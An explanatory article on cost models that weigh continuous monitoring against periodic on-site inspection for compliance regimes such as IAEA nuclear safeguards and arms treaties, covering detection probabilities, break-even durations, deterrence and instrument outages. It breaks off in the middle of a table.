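# Cost models comparing continuous monitoring with periodic on-site inspection

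## What is compared, and what counts as better

An inspectorate checks whether others are keeping a rule, such as a limit on what a factory releases into the air, a ban on diverting uranium from a nuclear plant, or a cap on what a data center may compute. It can monitor a site continuously, using instruments or resident staff, or send a team to inspect it periodically. Continuous monitoring has a high upfront cost but covers nearly every hour of the year. A visit costs much less, but a violation that begins and ends between two visits may leave nothing for inspectors to find. Cost models quantify this tradeoff so that an inspectorate can work out which method suits which kind of violation.

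Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA uses both continuous monitoring and periodic on-site inspection, often in the same building.

### The options

Visits differ mainly in how much the host, the inspected party, knows beforehand. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the standard agreement gives the state at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. A random inspection takes place on a date drawn by chance, while an unannounced inspection comes with no notice. An inspection can be random but still announced. If the team draws its date by chance and then telephones a week ahead, a host who needs two days to clean up has plenty of time. At fuel fabrication plants,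 the IAEA combines a random date with short notice, and the operator files operating data in near real time, so the inspectors have an up-to-date declaration to check when they arrive.

Resident inspectors stay at the site. The IAEA uses the term "continuous inspection" for work that keeps an unbroken record of what material is on site and where it moves, which may or may not require someone to be present all the time. A more restricted form is portal monitoring, a permanent watch over the exits and perimeter without free access to the interior, as at missile plants under US-Soviet arms treaties. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress, suggested portal monitoring for facilities too sensitive to let inspectors move freely inside.

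Unattended instruments, such as cameras, radiation detectors and flow meters, replace resident staff. Their housings show signs of tampering. Remote data transmission sends the readings straight to the inspectorate. If the readings are stored on site instead, the inspectorate learns of a violation only when an inspector collects them, however promptly the instrument recorded it.

Continuous monitoring is less continuous than the name suggests. According to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, the agency's surveillance cameras take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, depending on the site. Stills save battery life and are easier to review than film. Long intervals are enough in a storage hall, because moving the material requires a crane, which is slow to set up. It is useful to think of a camera in these models as a very frequent, very cheap and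 rather narrow visit, because both methods can then be compared by how often somebody or something looks.

Seals fall between continuous monitoring and periodic inspection. A seal on a container shows later that someone opened it, but does not stop them. The simplest kind the IAEA uses is a numbered metal cap, which works only in combination with visits. Inspectors replace the cap during a visit and take the old one back to headquarters, where staff compare its markings with a record made before issue. They check about 16,000 of these a year. Electronic seals send light through a loop of optical fiber at short intervals and log the time of every opening. Inspectors can read some of them remotely, which amounts to continuous monitoring of one door.

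### What each method costs

The same cost lines apply to both methods, in very different proportions.

| Cost line | Visits | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and installation | Portable instruments, seals | Cameras, sensors, housings, cabling; quarters for resident staff |
| Upkeep | Calibration of portable equipment | Repairs, batteries, replacements, software |
| Data review | A burst of work around each visit | Steady work all year |
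| Travel | Every visit | Service trips, alarm calls, staff rotation |
| Labor | Inspectors' days on site, in transit and resting | Reviewers and technicians, or full-time resident inspectors |
| Host cost | Escorts and concealment of secrets, every time | Site preparation at the start, then space, power and lasting protection of secrets |
| Disruption | Work that stops or slows during the visit | Mostly during installation and servicing |
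| False alarms | Few, and the team is already there | More frequent, and some require a special trip |

Inspection labor is usually measured in person-days. The IAEA's standard agreement defines a person-day as a day on which one inspector has access to a facility, for at most eight hours. An hour on site counts as a full person-day, but travel does not count, so the agency separately tallies calendar days in the field, which include travel and rest. Multiplying person-days by a daily salary therefore underestimates the labor cost of inspecting any distant site.

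More frequent monitoring produces more data to review. One camera taking a picture every ten minutes produces 52,560 pictures a year, and at one a second it produces about 31.5 million. Software picks out the frames with movement, and inspectors check only those against what the operator has reported.

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. In its statistical tests of nuclear accounts, the IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability, the chance that a test signals a loss when nothing is missing, at a small value such as 1%. As an illustration, if an automatic monitor had the same 1% rate on each independent check, one check a day would give three or four false alarms a year, and one an hour would give about 88. The agency does not treat an anomaly on a camera or seal as proof that material is missing, so someone eventually has to verify the material itself. An inspectorate that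 installs instruments to save on visits must therefore budget for visits to follow up their alarms.

OTA thought it would be a serious mistake in arms control to leave out host cost and disruption, which do not appear in the inspectorate's accounts. It named loss of sensitive information as the leading potential cost of on-site inspection and site preparation as the main financial one, with the inspected companies paying part of the bill. It also counted interference with normal industrial or military work, which is harder to price. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) takes the same broad view in its guide to cost analysis, *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992). OMB tells agencies to count costs to society, not just to the government, and to leave out sunk costs and pure transfers. If the inspectorate reimburses a host for escorts, the escorts therefore count once. If the operator had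 already installed a camera for its own purposes, the only cost to the regime is that of making the pictures trustworthy.

### Turning a purchase into an annual cost

Visits come with a natural annual cost: λ visits a year at c each make λc. Instruments come with a large bill at the start and smaller ones afterwards, so the purchase has to become a yearly sum before anyone can compare the two. The tool for this is the annuity factor,

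r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where r is the annual interest rate and n the number of years the equipment lasts. Multiplying the purchase price by this factor gives the constant yearly payment that would pay off the equipment, with interest, exactly when it wears out. Engineers call it the capital recovery factor. EPA's *Control Strategy Tool (CoST) Cost Equations Documentation* (2023) gives an algebraically identical formula, with which the US Environmental Protection Agency prices pollution controls, adding operation and maintenance separately.

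Suppose a set of instruments costs a hypothetical $1 million to buy and install and lasts ten years. For ten-year cost-effectiveness comparisons, OMB (2026) prescribes a real interest rate, with inflation removed, of 1.6%. At that rate the factor is 0.109, so the purchase costs about $109,000 a year. Adding an assumed $150,000 a year for upkeep, data review and service trips brings the annual cost of continuous monitoring, M, to $259,000. At an assumed $20,000 per visit, the same money would pay for just under 13 visits a year, or roughly one a month.

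The result depends more on the equipment's life than on the interest rate. If the instruments last only five years, for which the prescribed rate is 1.3%, the purchase costs about $208,000 a year, nearly twice as much as with a ten-year life. With a ten-year life and a 7% rate, it costs about $142,000 a year. The 7% rate is the base rate in OMB's circular for public investments and regulations that affect the general public. It is current policy again because OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked a 2023 revision and restored the 1992 text. The Treasury rate is appropriate for choosing between two ways of doing the same government job, but where most of the cost falls on private hosts, it seems prudent to try 7% as well.

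### Duration, probability, delay and availability

A shop owner who wants to keep unauthorized vans from parking in the loading bay can put up a camera or pay a warden to check the bay occasionally.

The violation duration, D, is how long the forbidden activity lasts, which here is how long the van stays. The comparison depends on D more than on any other quantity. Even a warden who visits rarely will catch a van that stays all day, but a van that stops for five minutes will nearly always be missed. The break-even duration, at which visits and continuous monitoring cost the same for equal detection probability, lies somewhere between the two.

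Detection probability is the chance of catching a violation. The IAEA calculates it from selection probability, the chance of looking while there is something to find, and identification probability, the chance of recognizing it. The warden has to walk past while the van is there and notice that it has no permit. The per-visit detection probability, p, is the chance that a visit made during a violation finds it. A host can lower p without ending the violation. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing nuclear material from another plant for the length of an inspection, so its inspectors sometimes visit several plants at once.

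Some violations leave evidence that remains after they end. A broken seal stays broken until somebody checks it, for example, though a van leaves no trace. The trace time is how long after a violation ends a visit can still find evidence of it. A long trace time makes visits much more effective, because the team doesn't have to arrive during the violation.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to its discovery. Two regimes can have the same detection probability and very different delays: if the shop owner watches the camera's recordings only on Fridays, the camera catches as many vans as before, up to a week late. Whether that matters depends on what the violator can do in the meantime. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, but would need three to twelve months starting from low-enriched uranium. (The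 agency's own term "detection time" means the time available for detection, which is a planning target; the delay is the time detection really takes.)

Monitoring equipment also breaks. Availability, A, is the share of time that the equipment works, and an outage is a period when it does not. An availability of 98% means about a week of outages a year. A remote link helps here too, because it can transmit the equipment's status, which lets technicians find and repair a fault before the next scheduled visit.

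### Three meanings of "outperforms"

A claim that cameras outperform inspectors, or the reverse, may refer to any of three comparisons. OMB's circular contains all three in general form.

- **Cost at equal detection:** fix the required detection probability, P*, and choose the method that reaches it for less money.
- **Detection at equal budget:** fix the money and choose the method with the higher detection probability.
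- **Total cost:** put a price on the harm from undetected violations, add it to the cost of verification, and choose the method with the lowest sum.

These can disagree even when every price is held constant. The loading bay can illustrate this with invented numbers. One unauthorized van comes each day, at a random moment in a ten-hour day, and stays half an hour. The camera costs $60 a day in total. It works 97% of the time and its reviewer recognizes 98% of the offending vans, so it catches about 95%. The warden charges $10 a round, spaces the rounds evenly at times drivers cannot guess, and recognizes every offender. If we ignore the ends of the day, each round adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catching the van.

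If the owner requires a 20% chance of catching the van, the warden is the cheaper choice, because four rounds achieve that for $40. The camera would detect far more than the owner requires, but the extra detection doesn't count in this comparison, and the owner can't buy part of a camera. Above a requirement of 30%, the camera becomes cheaper. If the owner instead has $60 a day to spend and wants the highest chance of catching the van, the camera is much better, since six rounds catch only 30% of vans.

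If each uncaught van costs the shop $40 in delayed deliveries and a caught van costs nothing, then doing nothing costs $40 a day. One round brings the total to $48 and the camera brings it to $62, so the best choice is to use neither. The camera becomes the best choice once the harm passes about $63 a van, and it remains so until about $2,800. Beyond that, the 5% of vans it misses cost so much that the owner should pay for twenty rounds and catch every van.

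Maintenance researchers mostly work with total cost. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* balances the cost of inspections against the cost of undetected failure when the tests themselves can err, and Lam and Yeh (1994), in *Comparison of sequential and continuous inspection strategies for deteriorating systems*, looked for the policies that minimize the long-run cost rate under each strategy. Total cost works for a pump because a pump has a price and doesn't change its behavior when the inspector stays away, as drivers do. An owner who chose "neither" because of only one van a day might soon have six, so a total-cost model of people has to include how the number of violations responds to the chance of being caught. This response can also help the inspectorate, since, as OTA noted, a cheater who worries about exposure may hold back even when detection is well short of certain.

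For a treaty, the larger difficulty is that nobody can put a defensible dollar value on the harm from an undetected missile. When analysts cannot value benefits in dollars, OMB accepts cost-effectiveness analysis, which covers comparisons at equal detection and at equal budget, and it mentions defense systems as a common case. Somebody must still choose the detection requirement or the budget. The IAEA commonly uses detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% when it decides how many items to sample. In the loading bay, the warden would be the better choice at 20% but not at 50% or 90%. OTA concluded that "how much verification is enough?" has no objective answer and remains a political, military and economic judgment.

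## Analytical models: how long the violation lasts

For a given detection requirement, the number of visits needed depends mainly on the violation duration, D. The simplest models assume a single site and instruments that never break down or raise false alarms. Continuous monitoring therefore detects every violation at a fixed annual cost, M, and nearly all the mathematics concerns visits.

### The chance that a visit coincides with a violation

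Suppose inspectors come every T years, so that λ = 1/T. If the host knows the dates and the violation leaves no evidence, the host can start any violation shorter than T after one visit and end it before the next, so the detection probability is zero however good the inspectors are. Instruments that run on a known timetable have the same weakness. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) cites Zou (2021), who used satellite measurements of air quality to identify breaches of the US Clean Air Act on days without monitoring.

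Now suppose the visits are still evenly spaced, but the inspectorate draws the first date by chance and the host doesn't know it. A violation shorter than T overlaps a visit with probability D/T, and the inspectors recognize it with probability p, so the chance of catching it is

pD/T.

A violation that lasts longer than the interval T between visits will be in progress during at least one visit. If its duration D is such that D/T is a whole number k plus a fraction f, it will be in progress during k visits for certain and one more with probability f. If each of these visits has an independent chance p of detecting the violation, the overall detection probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k (1 − pf).

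The trouble with even spacing is that the host sees the first visit and can work out the rest. Poisson timing removes this problem by making the chance of a visit tomorrow the same however long ago the last one was. The number of visits during a violation then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λD. Since only a fraction p of visits succeed, the number of successful ones has mean λpD, and the chance that there are none is exp(−λpD). The detection probability is therefore

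1 − exp(−λpD).

Under Poisson timing, the gaps between visits follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are very long. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) shows how a planner can build this into a timetable. Its example has five inspectors and an average gap of five days between visits to the same unit. It excludes any plan whose gaps differ significantly from an exponential distribution in a statistical test.

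The formulas give the following detection probabilities when p is 0.8. The columns for even spacing assume that the host cannot work out the dates.

| Violation duration | 10 visits a year, evenly spaced | 10 visits a year, Poisson | 30 visits a year, evenly spaced | 30 visits a year, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 2% | 7% | 6% |
| 7 days | 15% | 14% | 46% | 37% |
| 30 days | 66% | 48% | 97% | 86% |
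| 90 days | 97% | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |

The timing of visits hardly matters for very short violations, because two visits almost never fall within the same violation. For longer violations, Poisson timing wastes some visits by bunching them together.

Poisson timing also lengthens the mean detection delay. If a violation continues until inspectors find it, the average wait for the first evenly spaced visit is T/2. Each visit that misses the violation adds another T, and an average of 1/p − 1 visits miss it before one succeeds, so the mean delay is T(1/p − 1/2). Under Poisson timing, successful visits arrive at a rate of λp, so the mean delay is 1/(λp), or T/p, which is half an interval longer. At ten visits a year and p = 0.8, the mean delay is 27 days for even spacing and 46 days for Poisson timing.

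Whether unpredictability is worth this disadvantage depends on how closely violators track when the next inspection is due. Gandhi and colleagues studied US nursing homes, which get an unannounced inspection about once a year, but 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. The homes put less effort into care just after an inspection and more as the next one approaches, and patient survival follows the same pattern. In the study's simulations, making the same number of inspections unpredictable would save 10% more lives than inspections save now. This is a real but fairly small gain, about the same as from making 10% more inspections. Putting inspections on a fixed schedule would save 12.9% fewer lives than they save now.

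A field experiment in Chile found a stronger response. Chile bans the sale of overfished hake every September. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, randomly varied how often and how predictably government agents visited street markets, then sent mystery shoppers to find out what vendors were selling. Vendors hid the fish, or put it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August. Unpredictable visits reduced the true availability of hake much more than visits on a regular schedule. More frequent visits backfired because vendors learned the agents' routine sooner. In the formulas, p fell as λ rose, so an inspectorate that doubles its visits may get much less than double the effect.

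In theory, random timing also works better where the purpose is to change behavior. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, found that a constant chance of inspection is the cheapest way to keep a firm working hard, while scheduled reviews are better for a regulator that mainly wants information. If both matter, the best policy gives each firm a "holiday" from inspection after each visit, then returns it to the random pool. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, studied an agent working on a long project. They found random inspections best when the agent's effort mainly prevents a breakdown, and periodic ones best when it mainly speeds up success. Compliance with a prohibition looks more like preventing a breakdown. A holiday is also dangerous where a short violation does serious harm, because the violator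 knows when it won't be inspected.

### The break-even duration

To catch a violation of duration D with probability P*, an inspectorate using Poisson timing needs

λ = −ln(1 − P*) / (pD)

visits a year, at a cost of c each. Setting λc equal to M gives the break-even duration:

D* = −ln(1 − P*) c / (pM).

Visits are cheaper than continuous monitoring only for violations that last longer than D*. D* doubles if visits become twice as expensive and halves if continuous monitoring does.

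At a hypothetical site, a visit costs $100,000, continuous monitoring costs $3 million a year, p is 0.8 and the regime must catch 90% of violations. The monitoring budget would pay for 30 visits a year, and D* is about 35 days. If the regime must catch only 50% of violations, D* falls to about 10 days, and at 20% it falls to between three and four days. At 99%, it doubles to 70 days. The choice of P* therefore affects D* as much as a large error in the prices would.

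The timing of the visits also matters. If the 30 visits were evenly spaced and the host couldn't work out the dates, they would have at least a 90% chance of detecting any violation longer than about 20 days. Even if the dates were published, an uninterrupted violation of 25 days would always span at least two visits, which together would have a 96% chance of detecting it. A violator who could stop work for each visit would escape detection altogether. The Poisson figure of 35 days is therefore cautious, and suits a host who watches the inspectors closely and can pause at will.

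The comparison comes out differently if the budget is fixed instead. With $1 million a year, the inspectorate can afford ten visits, which catch about 14% of 7-day violations and 86% of 90-day violations. Visits are the better choice at this budget because continuous monitoring costs $3 million a year and can't be bought in part. With $3 million, the inspectorate could afford either method. Continuous monitoring would catch every violation, while 30 visits would catch 37% of the 7-day violations and more than 99.5% of the 90-day ones.

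### Evidence that outlasts the violation

These results assume that a visit must take place during the violation to detect it. If evidence remains for a trace time R afterwards, a visit can detect the violation at any point in a window of length D + R. The detection probability becomes 1 − exp(−λp(D + R)), and visits are cheaper whenever D + R exceeds D*.

How long a violation stays detectable can change which option is cheaper. If a violation at the hypothetical site lasts one day and leaves no trace, a 90% chance of catching it would take about 1,050 visits a year, or nearly three a day. Those visits would cost $105 million, so the $3 million monitoring system is far cheaper. If the violation instead leaves evidence that inspectors can recognize for 90 days, between 11 and 12 visits a year are enough. Even if seals and other preparations add an assumed $10,000 to each visit, the total is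 about $1.3 million, less than half the cost of continuous monitoring.

Tampering with a seal leaves a trace that lasts until the next check, so the duration of the violation does not affect the calculation. Inspectors who replace the seal at every visit get one chance to recognize tampering, so the detection probability equals the probability that they recognize it. If that probability is 90%, one visit a year meets the requirement and costs $100,000 plus the price of the seals.

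Detection with seals is slow. With yearly checks, inspectors discover a broken seal six months late on average. In the example with a 90-day trace, they find the one-day violation about a month after it ended. Such delays may be short enough to punish or deter a violator, but not to limit the consequences. Seals also work only where the violator has to open something. A host who can repair or remove the evidence before the next visit shortens the trace time R, so a careful inspectorate would set R to the shortest time the host could achieve.

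### Violations that last until somebody finds them

Some violations have no natural end, such as a secret stockpile or an unlicensed production line. Visits will find them eventually, and what matters is how much harm they do first. Suppose that violations begin at a rate of ν a year, each does harm worth h a year until inspectors find it, and every visit finds any violation in progress. With evenly spaced visits the mean delay is T/2, so the expected annual cost is

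c/T + νhT/2.

Longer intervals save money on visits and increase the harm. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

T* = √(2c/(νh)),

where the annual cost is √(2cνh). Continuous monitoring wins if M, plus the harm that occurs before somebody acts on its readings, comes to less than this. Maintenance engineers use a similar test: Huynh, Barros and colleagues (2011), in *A periodic inspection and replacement policy for systems subject to competing failure*, propose that a firm should justify buying condition-monitoring devices by the maintenance costs that the information would save.

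Suppose, again with invented figures, that a visit costs $100,000, a violation begins once every two years on average, and it does $10 million of harm a year while undetected. The best interval between visits is 0.2 years, or 73 days. Five visits a year cost $500,000 and the remaining harm averages $500,000 a year, for a total of $1 million. A monitoring system that costs $3 million a year would not be worth buying. If it still allowed one day of harm per violation, it would become worthwhile only if an undetected violation did at least about $98 million of harm a year.

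Poisson timing doubles the mean delay from T/2 to T, which raises the least cost to 2√(cνh). In the example, the inspectorate would make about seven visits a year, and the total would be $1.41 million. Unpredictable timing always raises the least cost by 41% in this model, because violations arrive at the same rate whatever the inspectorate does. The harm at which continuous monitoring becomes worthwhile falls by roughly half, to about $47 million a year.

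The total cost changes slowly around the best interval, which helps when nobody knows ν or h precisely. If five visits a year is best, making ten would raise the total by only 25%. Because T* depends on a square root, an inspectorate that overestimates the harm by a factor of four would make twice as many visits as is best.

If each visit detects an existing violation with probability p, the average delay is T(1/p − 1/2) rather than T/2. With p = 0.8, the minimum cost in the example rises from $1 million to $1.22 million. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for a more general case, in which inspections also take time and the failure rate can follow any pattern.

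### The origins of the model in maintenance

The square-root rule comes from the maintenance of machines that can fail without anyone noticing. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter, gives as examples a hospital's standby generator and a missile in storage. Either may have stopped working months ago, and the owner will find out only by testing it. Each test costs money, but an undiscovered failure leaves the owner unprotected.

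Wang (1992) found in *Modelling Condition Monitoring Inspection Using the Delay-Time Concept* that most inspection models closely resemble the one Barlow, Hunter and Proschan set out in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963). In that model, the owner learns of a failure only by inspection. Each inspection has a fixed cost, and so does each unit of time that a failure goes undiscovered. Inspections neither damage the system nor miss a failure. The owner wants the sequence of inspection dates with the lowest expected total cost. To find it, one guesses the first date, calculates the rest from it, and adjusts the guess until the intervals between inspections are sensible. This was hard before powerful computers were common, which is partly why later researchers looked for approximations.

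When failures are equally likely at all times, the best interval is constant, and *Inspection Policies* gives an exact equation for it. In the notation used here,

exp(νT) − (1 + νT) = νc/h.

For the example above, the exact answer is 72 days, and the square-root rule gives 73. The rule follows from the equation when νT is small, meaning that few intervals contain a violation. It has the same form as a classic formula for how often a shop should reorder stock, with the cost of an inspection replacing the cost of placing an order.

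If violations are more likely at some times than others, inspectors should visit more often at those times, but less than proportionally. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats checks as a continuous flow whose density can vary over time. The best density is proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so when the risk is four times as high, visits should be twice as frequent. For owners who don't know the probability of failure, the paper also derives a minimax schedule, which limits the worst-case cost.

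Wang had two practical doubts about the 1963 model. Somebody usually notices and repairs a failed machine without waiting for the next inspection, and the cost of an undetected failure is hard to estimate. For an inspectorate, the first doubt matters less because a violator works hard to hide the failure, but the difficulty of estimating the cost matters more, as with the undetected missile.

Some violations come to light without an inspection, for example through a defector or a leaked document. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* deals with the equivalent problem in machines, where symptoms appear some time after a failure and an inspection can find it sooner. In such cases, a visit helps only by revealing the violation earlier. An inspectorate with good informants should therefore make fewer visits than the square-root rule gives, as long as the informants would speak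 up fairly quickly.

Delay-time models, which Christer and colleagues have developed since 1973, add a warning period. A bearing, for example, develops a defect that an inspector could notice before it breaks down. The delay time is the period between when the defect becomes noticeable and the breakdown, which is not the same as the detection delay. An inspection during this period allows a repair before the breakdown. In *Maintenance Optimization*, Mazzuchi, van Noortwijk and Kallen (2007) calculate the average cost per unit of time by adding the cost of one inspection to the expected cost of the failures between inspections, then dividing the sum by the inspection interval.

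A violation with a fixed duration D fits this model if D serves as the delay time and a "failure" is a violation that ends before anyone finds it. Suppose each such escape does harm K, every visit succeeds, and visits are evenly spaced. When T is longer than D, a share 1 − D/T of violations escapes, the complement of the D/T derived earlier. The annual cost is then

c/T + νK(1 − D/T).

This cost has no minimum at an intermediate number of visits. If c is less than νKD, more visits always reduce the cost until T equals D and every violation overlaps a visit. If c is greater than νKD, every visit costs more than it saves, and the cheapest policy is to make none. The shop owner with the loading bay had the same all-or-nothing choice for the same reason. The square-root rule gives an intermediate number of visits only because a persistent violation does less harm when inspectors find it earlier.

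Maintenance theorists rarely studied unpredictable inspection times. *Reliability Modeling, Analysis and Optimization* includes a chapter that says it is the first paper to propose checking systems at random times. It proposes this because some jobs have irregular working cycles, which make a strict timetable impractical. Maintenance models can treat the failure rate as fixed because machines don't react to inspections.

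### Detection high enough to deter

One way to choose P* is to ask what would deter a violator. Suppose a violation brings a gain b, which the violator keeps even if caught, and detection brings a penalty γ. The violation doesn't pay if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so deterrence requires

P* > b/γ.

*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) uses this threshold, and the general approach goes back to Becker's 1968 work on the economics of crime. With a gain of $2 million and a penalty of $10 million, the inspectorate needs to catch just over 20% of violations. If detection also deprives the violator of the gain, the threshold is b/(b + γ), or 17%. At the hypothetical site with $100,000 visits and a $3 million monitoring system, a 20% requirement gives a break-even duration of less than four days. With a penalty of only $2.2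 million, the requirement would be 91% and the break-even duration about 37 days. Severe penalties therefore favor visits, provided that violators know the odds of detection and believe they will be penalized if caught.

The threshold is based on a fixed gain, but a violator often gains more by continuing longer. Suppose the gain accumulates at a steady rate g a year, visits follow Poisson timing, and detection ends the violation. In any short period dt, the violator gains g dt and risks an expected penalty of λpγ dt. The violation is unprofitable if λ exceeds g/(pγ). This condition doesn't depend on D, because a short violation is unlikely to coincide with a visit but also earns little. With a gain of $20 million a year, a penalty of $10 million and p = 0.8, anything above 2.5 visits a year is enough, at a cost of little more than $250,000. For deterrence, continuous monitoring is therefore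 most valuable against violations that bring a large gain quickly.

The square-root rule assumes a constant violation rate ν, which can't hold if detection deters people. Che and colleagues examine the problem with and without deterrence. In their model, opportunities to break a rule arise only when conditions are "high risk", which the inspectorate cannot observe directly. It chooses how intensively to monitor, at a cost, and suffers a loss from every violation it misses. They first assume that a fixed share of opportunities leads to violations, then let the people who get the opportunities decide whether to break the rule.

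When potential violators respond to the level of monitoring, the outcome depends heavily on whether the inspectorate can commit to that level in advance. Suppose it can't. If everyone broke the rule, it would monitor fully, and nobody would break the rule. It would then have no reason to pay for monitoring, so people would start again. In the only stable outcome, the inspectorate monitors just enough to leave potential violators indifferent between complying and breaking the rule, and they break it just often enough to make monitoring worth its cost.

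The figures in one of Che and colleagues' illustrations show how much it can cost an inspectorate to be unable to commit to a level of monitoring. Conditions are high-risk half the time, and during those periods there are four opportunities for violation per unit of time. Each missed violation costs 1, full monitoring costs 1.5 per unit of time, and a 30% chance of detection is enough to deter. An inspectorate that ignores past data and can't commit would see violations at 75% of opportunities and bear a total cost of 1.5 per unit of time. If it could commit to monitoring at slightly above 30%, its total cost would fall to about 0.45 and there would be no violations. Doubling the penalty halves the threshold to 15%, but without commitment the inspectorate responds by monitoring half as much, and violations stay at 75%.

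An inspectorate that monitors only where violations currently seem likely does no better in the long run than one that ignores its records, because it stops looking at places that seem safe and misses any change there. An inspectorate that also values information keeps monitoring those places a little longer than the immediate risk justifies. Violators know this, so they offend less, and higher penalties reduce violations again. The benefit disappears if violators can see the inspectorate's detection records.

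These results expose a problem with applying the square-root rule year after year. If regular visits cut violations to a quarter of their former rate, the rule halves the number of visits, which gives violators a reason to return. A treaty that fixes the number of visits in advance avoids this, because the inspectorate can't cut them after a few quiet years. Instruments also partly commit the inspectorate to monitoring, because their purchase price is already spent. Switching them off saves only their running cost, while canceling a visit saves all of c.

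## Analytical models: equipment faults, facility size and budget

The break-even durations so far assume a single site with instruments that detect every violation. Real instruments break down, miss some violations and raise false alarms, and most inspectorates must spread one budget over many sites. Random breakdowns have little effect on the comparison, but false alarms, the size of the site and gaps in coverage that the host can see may reverse its result.

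### Outages

Let q be the sensitivity of an instrument, the chance that it detects a violation if it is working. Let τ be the average length of an outage. A violation of duration D that starts at a random time finds the instrument working with probability A, the availability. Otherwise it starts during an outage, and the instrument gets its chance only if the outage ends before the violation does. If the lengths of outages follow an exponential distribution, this happens with probability 1 − exp(−D/τ), however long the outage has already lasted. The detection probability is therefore

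q[A + (1 − A)(1 − exp(−D/τ))].

With an availability of 98%, outages averaging three days and a violation lasting one day, the term in square brackets is 98.6%. If q is 95%, the instrument detects 93.6% of such violations, and most of the misses are due to its imperfect sensitivity. For a seven-day violation, the bracketed term rises to 99.8%. The formula slightly overestimates the detection rate, because it applies the full probability q even if the instrument starts working again only in the last minute of the violation.

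An availability of 98% is a demanding but realistic target. It is the minimum for each seismic, infrasound and hydroacoustic station in the network that monitors for nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to *Statistics and Failure Analysis of International Monitoring System* (Sid Ahmed, 2023). The accompanying poster, *Downtime Statistics and Failure Analysis of International Monitoring System*, reported that only about 73% of the primary seismic stations reached it, a share that had hardly changed since 2013. More than 90% of the infrasound stations, which pick up very low-frequency sound, reached it in 2022.

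The causes of the downtime show why average availability can mislead. At both types of station, equipment broke often but little data was lost as a result. A few problems with the host country led to much larger losses, because they often needed long discussions before anyone could fix them. An instrument that fails for 29 minutes every day and one that fails for 73 days once a decade both have 98% availability. The first would miss almost no violation lasting a week, while the second would leave a violator unmonitored for more than two months.

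The formula also assumes that the violator doesn't know when the instrument is down. A violation during an outage is the worst case because even a perfect sensor detects nothing without power. In the example, a host who starts a one-day violation as soon as an outage begins has a 72% chance of finishing before the instrument recovers, so the detection probability falls from nearly 99% to at most 28%. With 98% availability and three-day outages, the instrument fails about 2.4 times a year, so a host would get several such chances over a few years by waiting for outages, or could act sooner if able to cause one.

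One remedy is to treat every outage as an alarm and send a team. At the hypothetical site from the previous section, where a visit costs $100,000 and continuous monitoring costs $3 million a year, this would add about $240,000 a year, or 8%. It works if the inspectorate learns of the outage quickly through a remote link and the trace time is longer than the team's journey.

Another remedy is to install a second instrument. If two instruments each work 98% of the time and fail independently, both are down for only about three and a half hours a year. But instruments that share a power supply seldom fail independently, and Sid Ahmed found power to be one of the main sources of equipment downtime in the test-ban network.

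A communications failure is less serious than a sensor failure, because a sensor that stores its readings can send them later. The CTBTO, which runs the network, set a 99.5% availability requirement for the link that carries the stations' data (CTBTO, 2015). If a station with 98% availability and its link failed independently, both would be working 97.5% of the time, but readings stored while only the link was down could still be recovered. The IAEA's remote systems keep an internal recording as a backup for this reason. A broken link therefore lengthens the detection delay without necessarily lowering the detection probability.

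### Sensitivity and false alarms

An instrument that catches 95% of violations can't meet a 99% requirement on its own at any price, but an inspectorate can always raise its probability of detection by paying for more visits. At the hypothetical site, where p is 0.8, catching 99% of 90-day violations takes between 23 and 24 visits a year, or about $2.3 million. Catching the same share of seven-day violations takes 300 visits a year, or $30 million.

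Whether q is a ceiling depends on why the instrument misses violations. A camera that doesn't cover the back door will miss violations there however long they last, but a camera that misses them because each picture is a little unclear has more chances to catch a long one. A sensor with an independent 60% chance of recognizing a violation each day would catch 99.8% of violations that last a week.

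In the engineering thesis *Cost benefit analysis of condition monitoring systems for optimal maintenance decision making*, Wang (2013) pointed out that most studies of monitoring equipment assume perfect detection and no false alarms. Wang calculated how sensitive a monitoring system must be to pay for itself. In one example, a machine fails 6.7 times on average during its 20-year life, and catching a failure early saves $15,000. A monitoring system that also costs $15,000 needs to catch only one failure, so a sensitivity of 15% is enough. In a second example, where the failure rate falls as the machine ages, the system needs a sensitivity of 37%. The required sensitivity rises as failures become rarer, which is discouraging for a treaty under which almost no violations are expected. Wang counted failures of the monitoring system as an additional expense but didn't reduce the chance of detection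 while the system is broken.

False alarms are easier to add. If there are φ a year and the inspectorate answers each with a visit, the annual cost of continuous monitoring rises from M to M + φc. The break-even duration becomes

D* = −ln(1 − P*) c / [p(M + φc)].

At the hypothetical site, the automatic monitor from the earlier example, with a 1% false alarm rate and daily checks, would reduce the break-even duration for a 90% requirement from 35 days to 31. With hourly checks, there would be 88 false alarms a year, monitoring would cost $11.8 million, and the break-even duration would be nine days. If staff could dismiss nine in ten alarms from their desks, the inspectorate would avoid most of this cost, and the remaining trips would cost about $900,000 a year.

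It can also make the alarm less sensitive, but then the instrument misses more violations. Suppose a sensor makes one check a day, its readings vary according to a normal distribution, and a one-day violation raises the reading by three standard deviations. Changing the level at which the alarm goes off gives these results:

| False alarm probability per check | False alarms a year | Annual cost of answering them | Chance of catching the violation |
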